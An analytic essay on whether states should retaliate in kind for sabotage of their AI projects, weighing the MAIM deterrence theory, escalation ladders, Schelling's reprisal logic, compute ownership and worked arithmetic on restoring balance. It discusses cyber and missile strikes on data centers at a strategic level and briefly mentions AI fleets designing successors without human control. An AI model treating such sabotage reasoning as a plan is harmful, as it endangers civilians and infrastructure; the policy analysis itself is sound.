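# Retaliation in kind for sabotage of AI projects: strikes on the attacker's data centers, laboratories and companies

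## What retaliation in kind means when the target is an AI project

Retaliation in kind, or mirror-image retaliation, means responding to an attack by hitting the same kind of target. If the attack was on an artificial intelligence (AI) project, the victim retaliates in kind by sabotaging the attacker's AI data centers, laboratories or companies. Sabotage here means deliberate damage or disruption by cyberattack, insiders or physical force. It does not include spying, which leaves the target working.

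A government might have to decide whether to retaliate in kind after a company on its territory is training a new model and its largest cluster, many thousands of linked chips, fails. Investigators blame a rival state with as much confidence as the evidence allows. This step is called attribution, and in law it also requires showing that the state is responsible for the act. The government can then order its own services to do the same to the rival's clusters, hit something else, impose sanctions, or repair the damage and keep quiet. Meanwhile, the rival continues training its models, so every week of repair adds to its lead.

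### What there is to hit, and who owns it

A frontier AI project consists of the people, chips, power supply, data and software that a company or state uses to build its most capable models. The chips and the buildings around them are the bulkiest part. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) put the hardware for frontier work at billions of dollars, in data centers too large and hot to move underground easily. Cutting off a cluster's electricity stops it from working but leaves it intact. Anyone with a copy of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model. A thief can therefore wipe out the owner's lead without breaking anything, while destroying one copy achieves little if others survive. An attacker can also spoil a training run, the long computation that produces the weights, without touching the building. Staff have knowledge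 that isn't stored in any backup, and an attack on them is an attack on civilians. The company's business is also part of the project, because revenue from its customers pays for the research.

In the United States nearly all of this is private property, usually divided among several companies. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, with Google alone owning about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon. Sabotaging the cluster on which OpenAI trains would therefore damage another company's property and might disrupt service to that company's other customers. Developers and outside investors also own shares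 in some data centers through joint ventures, Epoch AI notes. The laboratory owns the weights, the training run and the business. Private utilities supply most of the power, though sometimes the operator supplies its own. xAI's Colossus, which drew 280 megawatts in 2025, relied on mobile generators because the local grid could not supply enough power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*.

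Chinese ownership is more mixed. Chinese companies held just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, which excludes smuggled chips and computing rented abroad. *Tech war* (Che, 2024) reported that local governments, state telecom operators and private investors were all paying for the country's data centers. The state's role may grow. TelecomTV's *China turns to telcos to manage $295bn AI infrastructure plan* relays a Bloomberg report that Beijing is drafting a five-year program of about 2 trillion yuan, under which the state-owned China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the sites. The plan is at an early stage. According to The Insider's *Китай потратит $295 млрд на сеть дата-центров, чтобы вытеснить Nvidia*, the sum excludes spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, and planners may also include the power grid, which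 would raise the total to at least 5 trillion yuan.

AI laboratories have become harder to class as private or state targets. DeepSeek, China's best-known AI developer, raised nearly $16 billion in 2026 from technology companies and some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. stol.it's *DeepSeek sammelt bei erster Finanzierungsrunde Milliarden ein* repeats a report, which Reuters could not confirm, that the state's AI investment fund was the only outside investor to receive voting rights. The Trump administration was reportedly discussing equity stakes in OpenAI and other US laboratories, according to The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* (2026). If those talks succeed, an attack on OpenAI would be an attack on a company that the US government partly owns.

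AI projects in the Gulf have both local and foreign owners. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up the AI company Humain in 2025, and American cloud companies run data centers in the region. Nvidia, the leading chip designer, calls computing projects supported by governments outside the United States "sovereign AI", and these made up around 15 percent of its AI sales in 2025. But Epoch AI finds that companies rather than states appear to own most of them. A strike on Gulf soil can thus hit an American company's property on the territory of a third state, and the strikes on data centers in the Iran war of 2026 showed that this can happen in practice.

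Similar targets may have very different kinds of owners. An American strike on a Chinese cluster could well hit a state enterprise, while a Chinese strike on an American cluster would harm shareholders and a company that had no say in whatever provoked it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and its ladder

Much of the published argument about sabotage between AI powers goes back to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a situation in which rivals answer any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state that alone possessed superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, might overpower every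 other state, and that no promise of good behavior would reassure the others. Rivals would therefore want to disrupt the project before it succeeded, and present-day projects are easy to disrupt. A state that understands this has reason not to make the bid.

The threatened measures form a ladder. The lowest rung is espionage to learn what a rival is building. Next is covert sabotage, which the victim may blame on bad luck or bad engineering. Overt cyberattacks follow, then kinetic attacks, which are physical strikes on facilities such as data centers. The top rung is broader hostilities, which extend to things other than AI that the rival values. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the ladder clear in advance. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives two reasons for climbing in steps: the rival gets a chance to back down, and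 the attacker finds out whether mild measures suffice before trying harsh ones.

Every step on this escalation ladder is an action by the state that wants to stop a project. That state acts in response to its rival's research, above all the use of a fleet of AI systems to design their own successors without human researchers, and no prior attack is required. Hendrycks and Khoja write in their reply to critics that "MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation." They add that it doesn't depend on attribution either, since the risk of sabotage can deter a project whether or not the victim ever learns who was responsible.

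How the sabotaged state responds is therefore a separate question, which the theory answers only in part. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a state hardens its facilities and dismisses negotiation, its rivals could justifiably consider "sober next steps". They also class sabotage of a bid for dominance as self-defense, which would leave the victim with little reason to retaliate. A government that has just lost its best cluster is unlikely to agree, particularly if it thought it was hosting an ordinary commercial project. The political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at the research organization RAND had called the threat of such sabotage "unilateral and coercive", a description that Hendrycks and Khoja quote in order to rebut it.

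Wildeford and Delaney, who criticize the theory, argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state could deter sabotage. The United States could commit in advance to massive retaliation, harden its projects and conceal their progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without agreed limits. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda also from MIRI, lists as unsolved whether sabotage would prompt further escalation, which responses are permissible after which provocations, and how a state could show that its strikes would fall only on data centers and not on cities. The word "retaliation" can mislead in this literature, because Barnett and Scher mostly use it for punishing forbidden AI development rather than for a victim's response to sabotage.

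Retaliation and prevention may be hard to tell apart in practice. If the saboteur also runs a frontier AI project, the victim has both a grievance against that project and, by MAIM's logic, a preventive reason to disable it. The saboteur sees a burning data center either way, and has to guess whether the retaliation is over or a campaign to end its AI program has begun.

### Four kinds of answer and three aims

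Retaliation in kind hits the same type of target as the original attack, but it can differ in severity. Firing a missile at a data center in response to malware hidden in another data center is still retaliation in kind, although it is two rungs higher on the escalation ladder. A government may instead strike a different type of target, such as a port, a bank or a military network. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which they read as saying that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response.

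Lawful pressure includes indictments of the people responsible, expulsions of diplomats and most sanctions. Lawyers call an unfriendly but lawful act retorsion. The last option is not to respond. The victim may choose this deliberately when the evidence is thin, or when admitting the damage would show the attacker how well the operation worked. The victim can repair and harden the project alongside any of the four responses, but a government that does only this has not retaliated as far as the attacker is concerned.

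The best response depends on what the government wants to achieve, and it might have at least three aims. One is to punish the attacker. For that, the government must identify the right culprit and harm it enough to hurt, but it has no special reason to choose an AI project as the target.

The victim may want to deter a repeat. For that to work, the attacker has to know who struck and why, and has to expect worse if it tries again. A covert strike won't deter an attacker that mistakes the damage for a cooling fault. MIRI's critique borrows deterrence theory's distinction between denial, which makes the unwanted act look likely to fail, and punishment, which threatens harm that outweighs the gain even if the act succeeds. Retaliation in kind can do some of both. It harms the attacker, and if the sabotage was meant to gain time in the race, an equal delay to the attacker's own project cancels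 that gain.

The government may instead want only to restore the balance in the race, in which case delaying the rival is enough. The delay serves this aim even if the rival doesn't know who caused it or didn't carry out the original attack, so a government that is falling behind has a motive to act on weak evidence. Theft could also serve this aim. One commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, defending MAIM, counts stealing a rival's weights as a kind of maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two states.

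Restoring a balance is difficult because equal damage can cause unequal losses. On Epoch AI's figures, if each side destroyed the other's chips amounting to 1 percent of the world's AI computing power, Chinese companies would lose about a fifth of what they own, and the five large American owners about a seventieth. These national totals overstate how well the United States could absorb an attack, since a frontier training run occupies a few sites and losing the right one could do serious harm. The delay from sabotage may also be short. MIRI notes that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to the last sound version, and that even Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges within its reach.

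### Where the three positions part

Some hold that a state should strike back in kind, because the prospect of losing its own AI program will make an attacker hesitate, and the strike itself will keep the attacker from holding the lead it sought through sabotage. Others oppose such strikes because they fail or because they lead to escalation. Both objections can apply to the same strike, since a raid may be too weak to slow a laboratory but conspicuous enough to provoke a response. A third position is to answer by other means, with legal and economic pressure or by reducing what an attacker gains from sabotage. Frelinger and Mueller's RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) takes the last approach and proposes to deter conflict over AI by making the whole AI ecosystem more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*,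 also written for RAND, combines resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. One question is whether states that suffer sabotage retaliate against companies. If they do, a government planning sabotage has to treat its own firms as likely targets. The usual evidence is Iran's attacks on Saudi Aramco and American banks after Stuxnet, though how far Stuxnet caused them is debatable.

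The case for answering in kind also depends on exchanges staying limited. MIRI's critique offers a little evidence that they would, from tabletop exercises in which teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret and both carried on at reduced speed. The author concedes that the sample is small, and the players faced no pressure from voters or generals. The case for other means depends on whether indictments, sanctions and resilience change an attacker's behavior or only express disapproval.

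A state whose AI firms are private, visible and spread across allied territory could also lose more from mutual sabotage than a rival with fewer or better guarded sites, even if it struck harder than the rival did. International law may rule out some options too. It lets a wronged state take countermeasures short of force, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the wrongdoer stop or repair the harm. A state cannot lawfully take them for revenge or to catch up in a race.

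## The case for striking the attacker's AI projects in return

The case for retaliation in kind draws on Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang for a claim about who counts as the aggressor when one state sabotages another's AI project. Most of the reasons for choosing a matching target come from Cold War deterrence theory, above all the work of the economist Thomas Schelling. The two sources fit together imperfectly because MAIM, the theory of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, is about striking first, and a state that retaliates strikes second.

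### Self-defense

The self-defense argument starts from MAIM's premise that the only state with superintelligence could overpower its rivals. In a Lawfare podcast, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks gives examples of what could make this possible: AI that finds nuclear submarines at sea, or missile defenses good enough to blunt a retaliatory strike. A rival that waited for these capabilities to appear might no longer be able to resist.

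Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that the bid for dominance is the coercive act, and that critics of sabotage mistake "self-defense for aggression". They call the threat of sabotage proportionate when a rival seeks complete power, and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. They concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation. But they expect norms to change and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

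Whether this argument justifies retaliation depends on what each side was building. Suppose state A is about to automate its AI research and sabotages its closest competitor, state B, in order to finish first. Hendrycks and Khoja think others may disrupt a bid for dominance like A's, so B could strike A's project in self-defense even if A had not sabotaged B. But if B was making the bid and A sabotaged it out of fear, then by the same reasoning A was defending itself. The argument would not justify B's retaliation in that case, because it would only protect B's attempt at dominance.

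The case for striking back at the attacker's AI projects is moral and strategic rather than legal. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* explains that, under the UN Charter, a state may use force in self-defense only against an actual or imminent armed attack, and the force must be necessary and proportionate.

### Why the threat has to run both ways

If state A can wreck state B's clusters and B cannot reach A's, the threat of sabotage restrains only B. A can then seek dominance itself and use sabotage to keep B behind. The threat restrains both states only if each can damage the other's AI projects and expects the other to do so.

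Hendrycks made a version of this argument on the podcast, using power grids as his example. He said China could take down an American grid without great difficulty, "but we would probably do the same back to them", and that the two economies depend on each other too much for either side to gain. In this example, fear of retaliation protects the grid, and he expected a similar shared vulnerability in AI. Six months later, he and Khoja wrote that MAIM rests on preemption instead. Both claims can be true if the threat of preemption discourages bids for dominance and the threat of retaliation protects ordinary AI projects from opportunistic sabotage. Hendrycks and his coauthors have developed only the argument about preemption.

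They also present it partly as a forecast and partly as advice. Hendrycks told Lawfare that he was describing where the world might be later, but he also thought it made sense for the United States to prepare cyberattacks on rival data centers and the power plants around them. Varun Krovi, the director of the CAIS Action Fund, is less tentative and calls the paper "a call to action" in the fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*.

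### A matching target as a message

Schelling thought that governments tend to retaliate in kind. If the Soviet Union restricted the travel of American diplomats, the United States would first think of restricting Soviet diplomats, not of retaliating over fisheries or trade. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) excerpts the passage from his book *Arms and Influence* (1966). Schelling argued that adversaries in a crisis communicate mostly through their actions, so those actions have to form a simple pattern that the other side will recognize. If A sabotages a data center and B hits a data center in return, A can see what the strike was for, whereas a strike on a port would leave A wondering whether a wider campaign had begun.

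By striking only AI facilities, the retaliating state can also suggest a limit to the conflict. Schelling observed that armies can keep to "no gas" more easily than to "some gas", because once some is allowed they can argue about how much and where. "AI facilities only" might work as a similar limit, though a less clear one, since many data centers also serve ordinary customers and some share a power plant with a city.

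Schelling's example of a well-designed reprisal was the American bombing of North Vietnamese naval bases in August 1964, after reports that patrol boats had attacked a US destroyer in the Tonkin Gulf. According to an April 2024 essay in the New Statesman, he considered the raids appropriate because they hit facilities connected with the alleged attack, and "neat" because they happened once and then stopped. Schelling distinguished a reprisal, which punishes a breach of the rules, from wider military action that tries to change the rules. A government following his advice after AI sabotage would strike one comparable facility, explain why, and stop. But according to the essay, the American allegation was wrong, so the North Vietnamese did not pick up the message, and later attempts to send subtle messages by bombing Vietnam had a poor record.

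Proponents of MAIM also want limits, but on the saboteur. Hendrycks borrowed the Cold War idea of city avoidance, under which each side aims its nuclear weapons at military bases and spares cities. He wanted sabotage of AI to be similarly narrow, and thought physical strikes on data centers would be needlessly hostile when milder measures were available. Hendrycks and Khoja add that early, mild sabotage can tell a rival that it has crossed a line when other communication has failed. They do not argue, as Schelling does, that the victim should send a message back by choosing a matching target.

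### What the attacker values, and what no answer invites

A threat of punishment works best against something the other government values, and a state that sabotages a rival to win the AI race has shown how much it values its own AI program. This principle comes from general deterrence theory. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, gives the reason to think that governments will value AI so highly.

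But the principle does not always favor a matching target. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended tailoring deterrence to each potential adversary, and some leaders may fear for their money or their hold on power more than for their data centers. Rehman and his RAND colleagues also doubt that the threat would stop a determined racer, since giving up an AI program would leave it about as badly off as losing the program.

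A threat to retaliate in kind may at least be easy to believe. Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment* that the hardest part of deterrence is communicating one's own intentions, and that a threat of war must not sound like a bluff. An attacker might well doubt that B would go to war over a damaged cluster, but it has less reason to doubt that B would damage a cluster in return. Hendrycks and Khoja give some reason to think that vaguer and harsher threats work too. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to some cyberattacks, and no rival has taken down the US grid to find out which ones. That record is hard to interpret, because China and Russia may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone.

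If B does not answer, A may conclude that sabotage has few consequences and do it again. The Defense Science Board warned of operations that each seem inconsequential but together amount to "death by 1,000 hacks". An attacker could slow an AI laboratory this way by spoiling one training run after another, each time doing too little damage to provoke a government. A response might help because, in Schelling's account, a reprisal is something a state had been holding back and would have continued to hold back if the other side had kept to the bargain. An attacker that never suffers the reprisal has less reason to keep to the bargain.

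"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, doesn't make this argument, which fits poorly with its theory. The paper favors repeated and escalating pressure on a state that is bidding for dominance, while this argument favors letting that state deter the pressure. The argument also supports retaliation in general more than retaliation in kind, since the state could also respond with sanctions or a strike on a military network.

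### Restoring the balance

Hendrycks and Khoja describe the threat of sabotage as an effort to maintain "some balance of power", by which they mean preventing a monopoly. A victim of sabotage, however, may want only its old position back. Schelling treated recovering lost ground as a separate motive from punishing or warning. His example, also among the Isegoria extracts, was China's entry into the Korean War. He thought China entered mainly because it needed to stop the Americans from conquering all of Korea, not because the United States had suddenly broken a rule.

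Calculating how to restore the old position is harder than it looks. Suppose A has 100 units of computing power and B has 60, so A has 1.67 times as much. A then destroys 20 of B's units.

| Situation | A's units | B's units | Ratio of A to B | A's lead in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sabotage | 100 | 60 | 1.67 | 40 |
| After A destroys 20 of B's units | 100 | 40 | 2.5 | 60 |
| If B then destroys 20 of A's units | 80 | 40 | 2.0 | 40 |
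| If B instead destroys about 33 of A's units | 67 | 40 | 1.67 | 27 |

Equal retaliation can mean destroying the same number of units or the same share. A destroyed 20 of B's 60 units of computing power, or a third, and a third of A's 100 units is about 33. To restore its relative position, B has to destroy its own loss times the original ratio of A's computing power to B's, here 20 times 1.67. The weaker side therefore always has to destroy more than it lost to regain its relative position.

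The stronger side, by contrast, can restore the ratio by destroying fewer units than it lost. If B had attacked first and destroyed 20 of A's units, A could have restored the ratio by destroying only 12 of B's. Destroying 20 instead would have left A with 80 units to B's 40, a larger relative lead than it started with. A rule of one unit for one unit therefore favors the stronger state, whoever attacks first.

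B could instead destroy only 20 units if it cared about the absolute gap, which would then return to 40. Which measure matters depends on how computing power turns into better AI, and the two governments have good reason to choose different ones. A will notice that it lost 33 units after destroying 20 and may call that escalation. If A then destroys another 13 of B's units so that each side has lost 33, B is left with about 27 and the ratio returns to 2.5. No level of damage satisfies both rules, so a reprisal that B considers exact will look excessive to A.

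The larger strike also leaves both states with a third less computing power than they had. Defenders of *Superintelligence Strategy* might welcome that. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that mutual deterrence slows both sides' AI development, whereas a race speeds it up. But deterrence does this without destroying anything, and an actual exchange of strikes may benefit states that took no part in it. A state with 50 units, which started behind B, would now be ahead of it.

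### When the saboteur believes it was defending itself

A may have sabotaged B because it feared B's project. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives about a 70 percent probability to one premise of MAIM, that China would expect a rival's superintelligence to disempower it. A government that expected this would see its own sabotage as defensive and B's retaliation as a new attack.

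In a War on the Rocks article about Schelling's work, the political scientist Robert Jervis recalled two competing models of such conflicts. In the deterrence model, firmness restrains an aggressor. In the spiral model, each side arms or attacks out of fear, and its firmness confirms the other's fears. Retaliation is good policy in the first case and makes things worse in the second, and B may not know which case it is in. If norms shift toward accepting sabotage, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, more saboteurs will sincerely think they were in the right.

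Announcing that a reprisal is over may not end the exchange either. In April 2024, Iran fired drones and missiles at Israel after an attack on its consulate in Damascus, and told the UN Security Council that it considered the matter concluded. Israel promised a "significant, powerful response" anyway. According to the New Statesman essay, when both sides want to show that every wrong will be punished, neither feels able to let the other strike last.

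Defenders of retaliation can reply that A's fear does not oblige B to accept the damage. If it did, any state could sabotage its rivals and plead fear afterwards. B could also try to show that the fear was mistaken. Hendrycks and Khoja propose data center inspections and checks on the location of chips, which might show that B was not letting AI systems design their successors without human control. B would probably be reluctant to open its data centers to a state that had just sabotaged one, so the inspections would need to be in place before any attack. None of this helps B if A was right about the project, because by MAIM's reasoning B should then give up the bid and not retaliate.

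### Attribution, reach and lasting damage

The case holds only if B can identify the attacker while a response can still make a difference. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from fully automated AI research to superintelligence at months to years, although their critic David Abecassis thinks it could be days to weeks. A six-month investigation might be quick enough on the first estimate but too slow on the second. But a hurried investigation can lead a state to retaliate on mistaken evidence, as happened in the Tonkin Gulf reprisal.

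B must also be able to reach a comparable target. Hendrycks and Khoja think capable states can do this now, because security at most laboratories is lax and improving it would take time and make the laboratories less competitive. Kutuzov, writing for the news site Oninvest, notes that the MAIM paper described physical strikes on data centers as unlikely, and that attacks on Amazon's Middle Eastern sites followed about a year later.

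*Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend only on missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. A state that had suffered a quiet cyberattack would then have to choose between bombing the attacker's data centers and leaving them alone.

The damage also has to last. MIRI notes that proposals to stop dangerous AI by destroying data centers assume that doing so would forestall smarter-than-human systems. Retaliation can succeed without forestalling them, because B only needs to delay A for as long as A delayed B. In the example, suppose A can rebuild 5 units a month and B can rebuild 3. Both recover their losses, 33 units for A and 20 for B, in just under seven months, and the ratio stays at 1.67 throughout. If A can rebuild 10 units a month, it is back to 100 in a little over three months, when B has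 only 50.

Hendrycks and Khoja believe that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years, which would make the damage last longer. Blocking the supply would also hurt B's recovery if both states depend on the same suppliers. A state that loses chips could still use stolen models. Wildeford and Delaney argue that China could stay competitive by stealing American models even if its own AI industry fell behind. A saboteur that had copied B's weights before attacking could keep using them after losing a third of its computing power.

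## The case that striking back in kind fails or spirals

Critics of sabotaging a rival's AI projects often raise two objections together. They argue that sabotage achieves too little, because a state can replace its chips, restore models from copies and keep what its researchers have learned. They also argue that it could start a war, because a government may treat a strike on its own soil as the first attack.

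Most of these critics were writing about MAIM, and so about sabotage meant to stop a project before it succeeds. A state that retaliates may only want to delay the attacker by as much as it was delayed, so some of the criticisms apply less strongly to retaliation and others more strongly.

### The comparison with nuclear retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that make nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is an unmistakable trigger, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, enough weapons survive to hit back, and the counterstrike will almost certainly get through. Nuclear weapons are also hard to lose control of, and both sides understand all this in advance. Wildeford and Delaney think AI sabotage lacks the clear trigger, the visibility, the attribution and the shared understanding, and they doubt that it has the other three.

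Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the seven conditions are the wrong standards, because MAIM is about preemption. Jason Ross Arnold's critique in AI Frontiers, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, draws the same distinction between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. But a state that plans to retaliate is relying on the kind of deterrence those conditions describe, so the reply doesn't help it.

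Defenders have a better answer on whether the victim could still strike back. A commenter defending MAIM in response to Wildeford and Delaney's essay sees no reason why sabotaging a rival's AI project would generally stop that rival from sabotaging yours. That seems right for now, because a country's hackers and missiles don't depend on the data center it has just lost, but it may not remain so. Michael Mazarr recounts that he and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller argued in 2025 that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone hit it could then block the attack. If sabotage delayed the victim long enough for the attacker to get there first, the victim's response would come too late.

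### Damage that does not last

Copies of the weights limit the damage a strike can do, and a country whose stock of AI chips is growing fast can soon make up for the chips it loses. Suppose the stock doubles every year, and the country keeps adding chips as planned after a strike. If the strike destroys half the stock, the country is back to its old total in about seven months, or about eleven months if the strike destroys 90 percent. The delay is shorter for later projects. Without a strike, the country would have eight times its original stock after three years. Losing 90 percent at the start postpones that by less than two months, because most of those chips hadn't been made when the strike happened.

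This assumes that investors keep paying and chip factories keep working. Hitting the factories would do more lasting damage, but it would no longer be retaliation in kind for an attack on a data center, and many of the most advanced factories are in Taiwan.

A country that has been struck can also concentrate its surviving chips in one laboratory. Suppose the leading laboratory uses 25 percent of the country's chips, and a strike destroys half of everyone's. If the government then gives that laboratory 90 percent of the surviving chips, it will have 45 percent of the original total. Other companies and their customers would lose most of their remaining computing power, but a government that has just been attacked may be willing to impose that loss.

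Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum add in *Against racing to AGI* that AI also advances through better algorithms and hardware, which don't depend on large clusters in known places. They conclude that deterrence could slow AI development but is unlikely to halt it permanently. Developers may eventually be able to advance frontier AI without very large data centers, as methods improve and they learn to train models across many sites. David Abecassis points out in MIRI's critique that malicious software may have limited reach, because the chips may be of different makes and belong to different organizations, and operators who notice an attack can cut the power before it spreads.

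Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept that sabotage only delays AI projects. They say MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence, and that it aims to hold off destabilizing projects for some years until states can agree on something more stable. Even a state determined to race would have to divert resources from research to protection, and might choose less risky methods to avoid provoking its rivals.

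A stronger reply is that a short delay may be all the retaliating state needs. Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States in 2025, and a seven-month setback is longer than that lead. So the denial objection doesn't defeat retaliation meant to restore the balance, provided the state responds quickly and the attacker needs the lost chips for its current work.

The objection applies more strongly to retaliation as a deterrent. Abecassis doubts that delay alone would deter a state that thinks it is competing for world dominance. An attacker that expects to gain ten months from sabotage and lose seven to the reprisal still expects to end up three months ahead. A reprisal that always set the attacker back by at least as much as it had gained would make the sabotage pointless, but the victim cannot promise that, because the attacker's recovery depends partly on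 how much it is willing to spend.

### From weak damage to a wider war

Abecassis's argument also connects the two objections. If attacks on AI projects only delay them, a state that wants to deter its rival has to threaten other things the rival values. That is a shift from denial to punishment, which he considers more likely to escalate.

The RAND critics argue that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. That is a serious problem for a plan to shut down a rival's AI program. A matching reprisal might need to hit only one target, but one out of hundreds may be too few to matter, and each additional target makes the operation look more like a war.

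A single strike could start a spiral of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney observe that people treat training an AI model as a normal, legitimate activity and firing missiles at data centers as unacceptable. The targeted government would see an attack on its territory, possibly with deaths among civilian staff, and wouldn't know whether more strikes were coming. If its armed forces also used the data center, the strike could look like an attempt to weaken them before a larger attack.

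Whether a government sees a retaliatory strike as a limited reply depends partly on whether it thinks about AI as the government striking back does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) that "key stakeholders have to already believe in MAIM for MAIM to work," and they worry that the message won't have reached someone important. According to Mazarr, most reports on official thinking in China agree that Chinese experts don't currently see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. A government that thinks this way could see a strike on its largest computing cluster as an attack on its economy rather than a message about the AI race. The 70 percent estimate from IAPS doesn't contradict this, since it concerns what China would expect if a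 rival built superintelligence, while Mazarr describes what Chinese experts think now.

American officials may not treat attacks on AI projects as a special category either. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) treats the theory of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang as an example of technologists' hype about military AI. If many defense officials agree with her, they would see an attack on an American laboratory as an attack on the United States.

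Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr expected constant threats of sabotage to produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other's research almost to the point of paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make a race to superintelligence dangerous even without MAIM. They also say agreed escalation ladders, talks about red lines and inspections would make conflict less likely than it is by default.

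The first answer has some force as a defense of MAIM, but it doesn't justify a reprisal, because even if the race is already dangerous, the victim can choose not to add another strike. The second answer could help, but rivals would have to agree on the ladder before the first attack, and it won't help much if they disagree about which rung a strike belongs on. A stronger reply to the escalation objection is that many possible reprisals are covert and do no physical damage. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, covert sabotage by both sides was common, and he calls the resulting dynamic stable. The objection is therefore much stronger against missiles and bombs than against cyberattacks, as long as cyberattacks still work.

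### When only missiles are left

Strikes in kind may stop working. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect security at frontier AI projects to improve as governments come to see more at stake. They say the projects could use many AI systems to find and fix flaws in their own software, and could keep out saboteurs with better physical security and monitoring. They add that capable states already find it hard to do severe, targeted damage by cyberattack, and that even in wars, few cyberattacks have had a large effect.

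If quiet sabotage became impossible and only missiles were left, a state could no longer test a rival's reaction with something mild. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how this could go wrong. One state might wrongly believe that its rival is training its most advanced model in a particular data center, perhaps because the rival has started hiding its work. To keep its threat believable, the first state would have to consider firing missiles at that building, which would risk nuclear war over a mistake.

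The situation could become unstable well before every project is secure. According to the paper, it would be enough for some states to have no quiet way to attack, or only quiet attacks that did too little damage. A difference in defenses would also favor the better protected side in an exchange of reprisals. That side could sabotage its rival with malware, knowing that the rival's only comparable response was a missile, which the rival might well be afraid to fire.

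MAIM's defenders want to prevent this by keeping AI projects vulnerable. The commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggests that states could agree to keep their computing power in a few large sites, disclose what they use it for and avoid hardening it. A state could also threaten to sabotage any large underground data center that a rival started building. The commenter concedes that limited visibility and unreliable attacks will eventually need attention, but doesn't think they are a problem while security is terrible and there are few frontier data centers.

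That reply is reasonable for the near term but much less convincing after an attack, because a state that has just lost a cluster to sabotage will want to protect its others. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat hardening, combined with a refusal to negotiate, as confirmation of hostile intent, so the victim might provoke its rivals just by defending itself. It is uncertain how soon missiles could become the only option, because AI may help attackers find flaws as quickly as it helps defenders fix them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say nobody yet knows which side will benefit more.

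They don't reject deterrence altogether, because an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of nuclear war and they can't say which risk is greater. Deterrence might also buy time for AI safety research. But these benefits come from a threat that prevents an attack, and by the time a state is deciding whether to retaliate, the threat has failed at least once.

### Sabotage or an ordinary failure

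The attacked state may not know that it was attacked. Covert sabotage, which Hendrycks and colleagues place low on their escalation ladder, can pass for an accident. Training runs also fail because of faulty chips, software bugs or bad data, and a model may disappoint because a research idea didn't work. A saboteur who wants to avoid retaliation will try to cause damage that looks like one of these failures.

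A simple calculation, with invented numbers, gives an idea of how hard this makes the decision. Suppose one in ten serious training failures in state B is sabotage and the rest are accidents. Investigators find suspicious traces in 80 percent of the sabotaged runs, but also in 10 percent of the accidental failures, because large networks always contain some activity that nobody can explain. When they do find traces, the probability of sabotage is

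(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.47.

So sabotage is still slightly less likely than an accident. If the investigators are also only 70 percent confident that any sabotage came from state A, the probability that A damaged this run is about a third.

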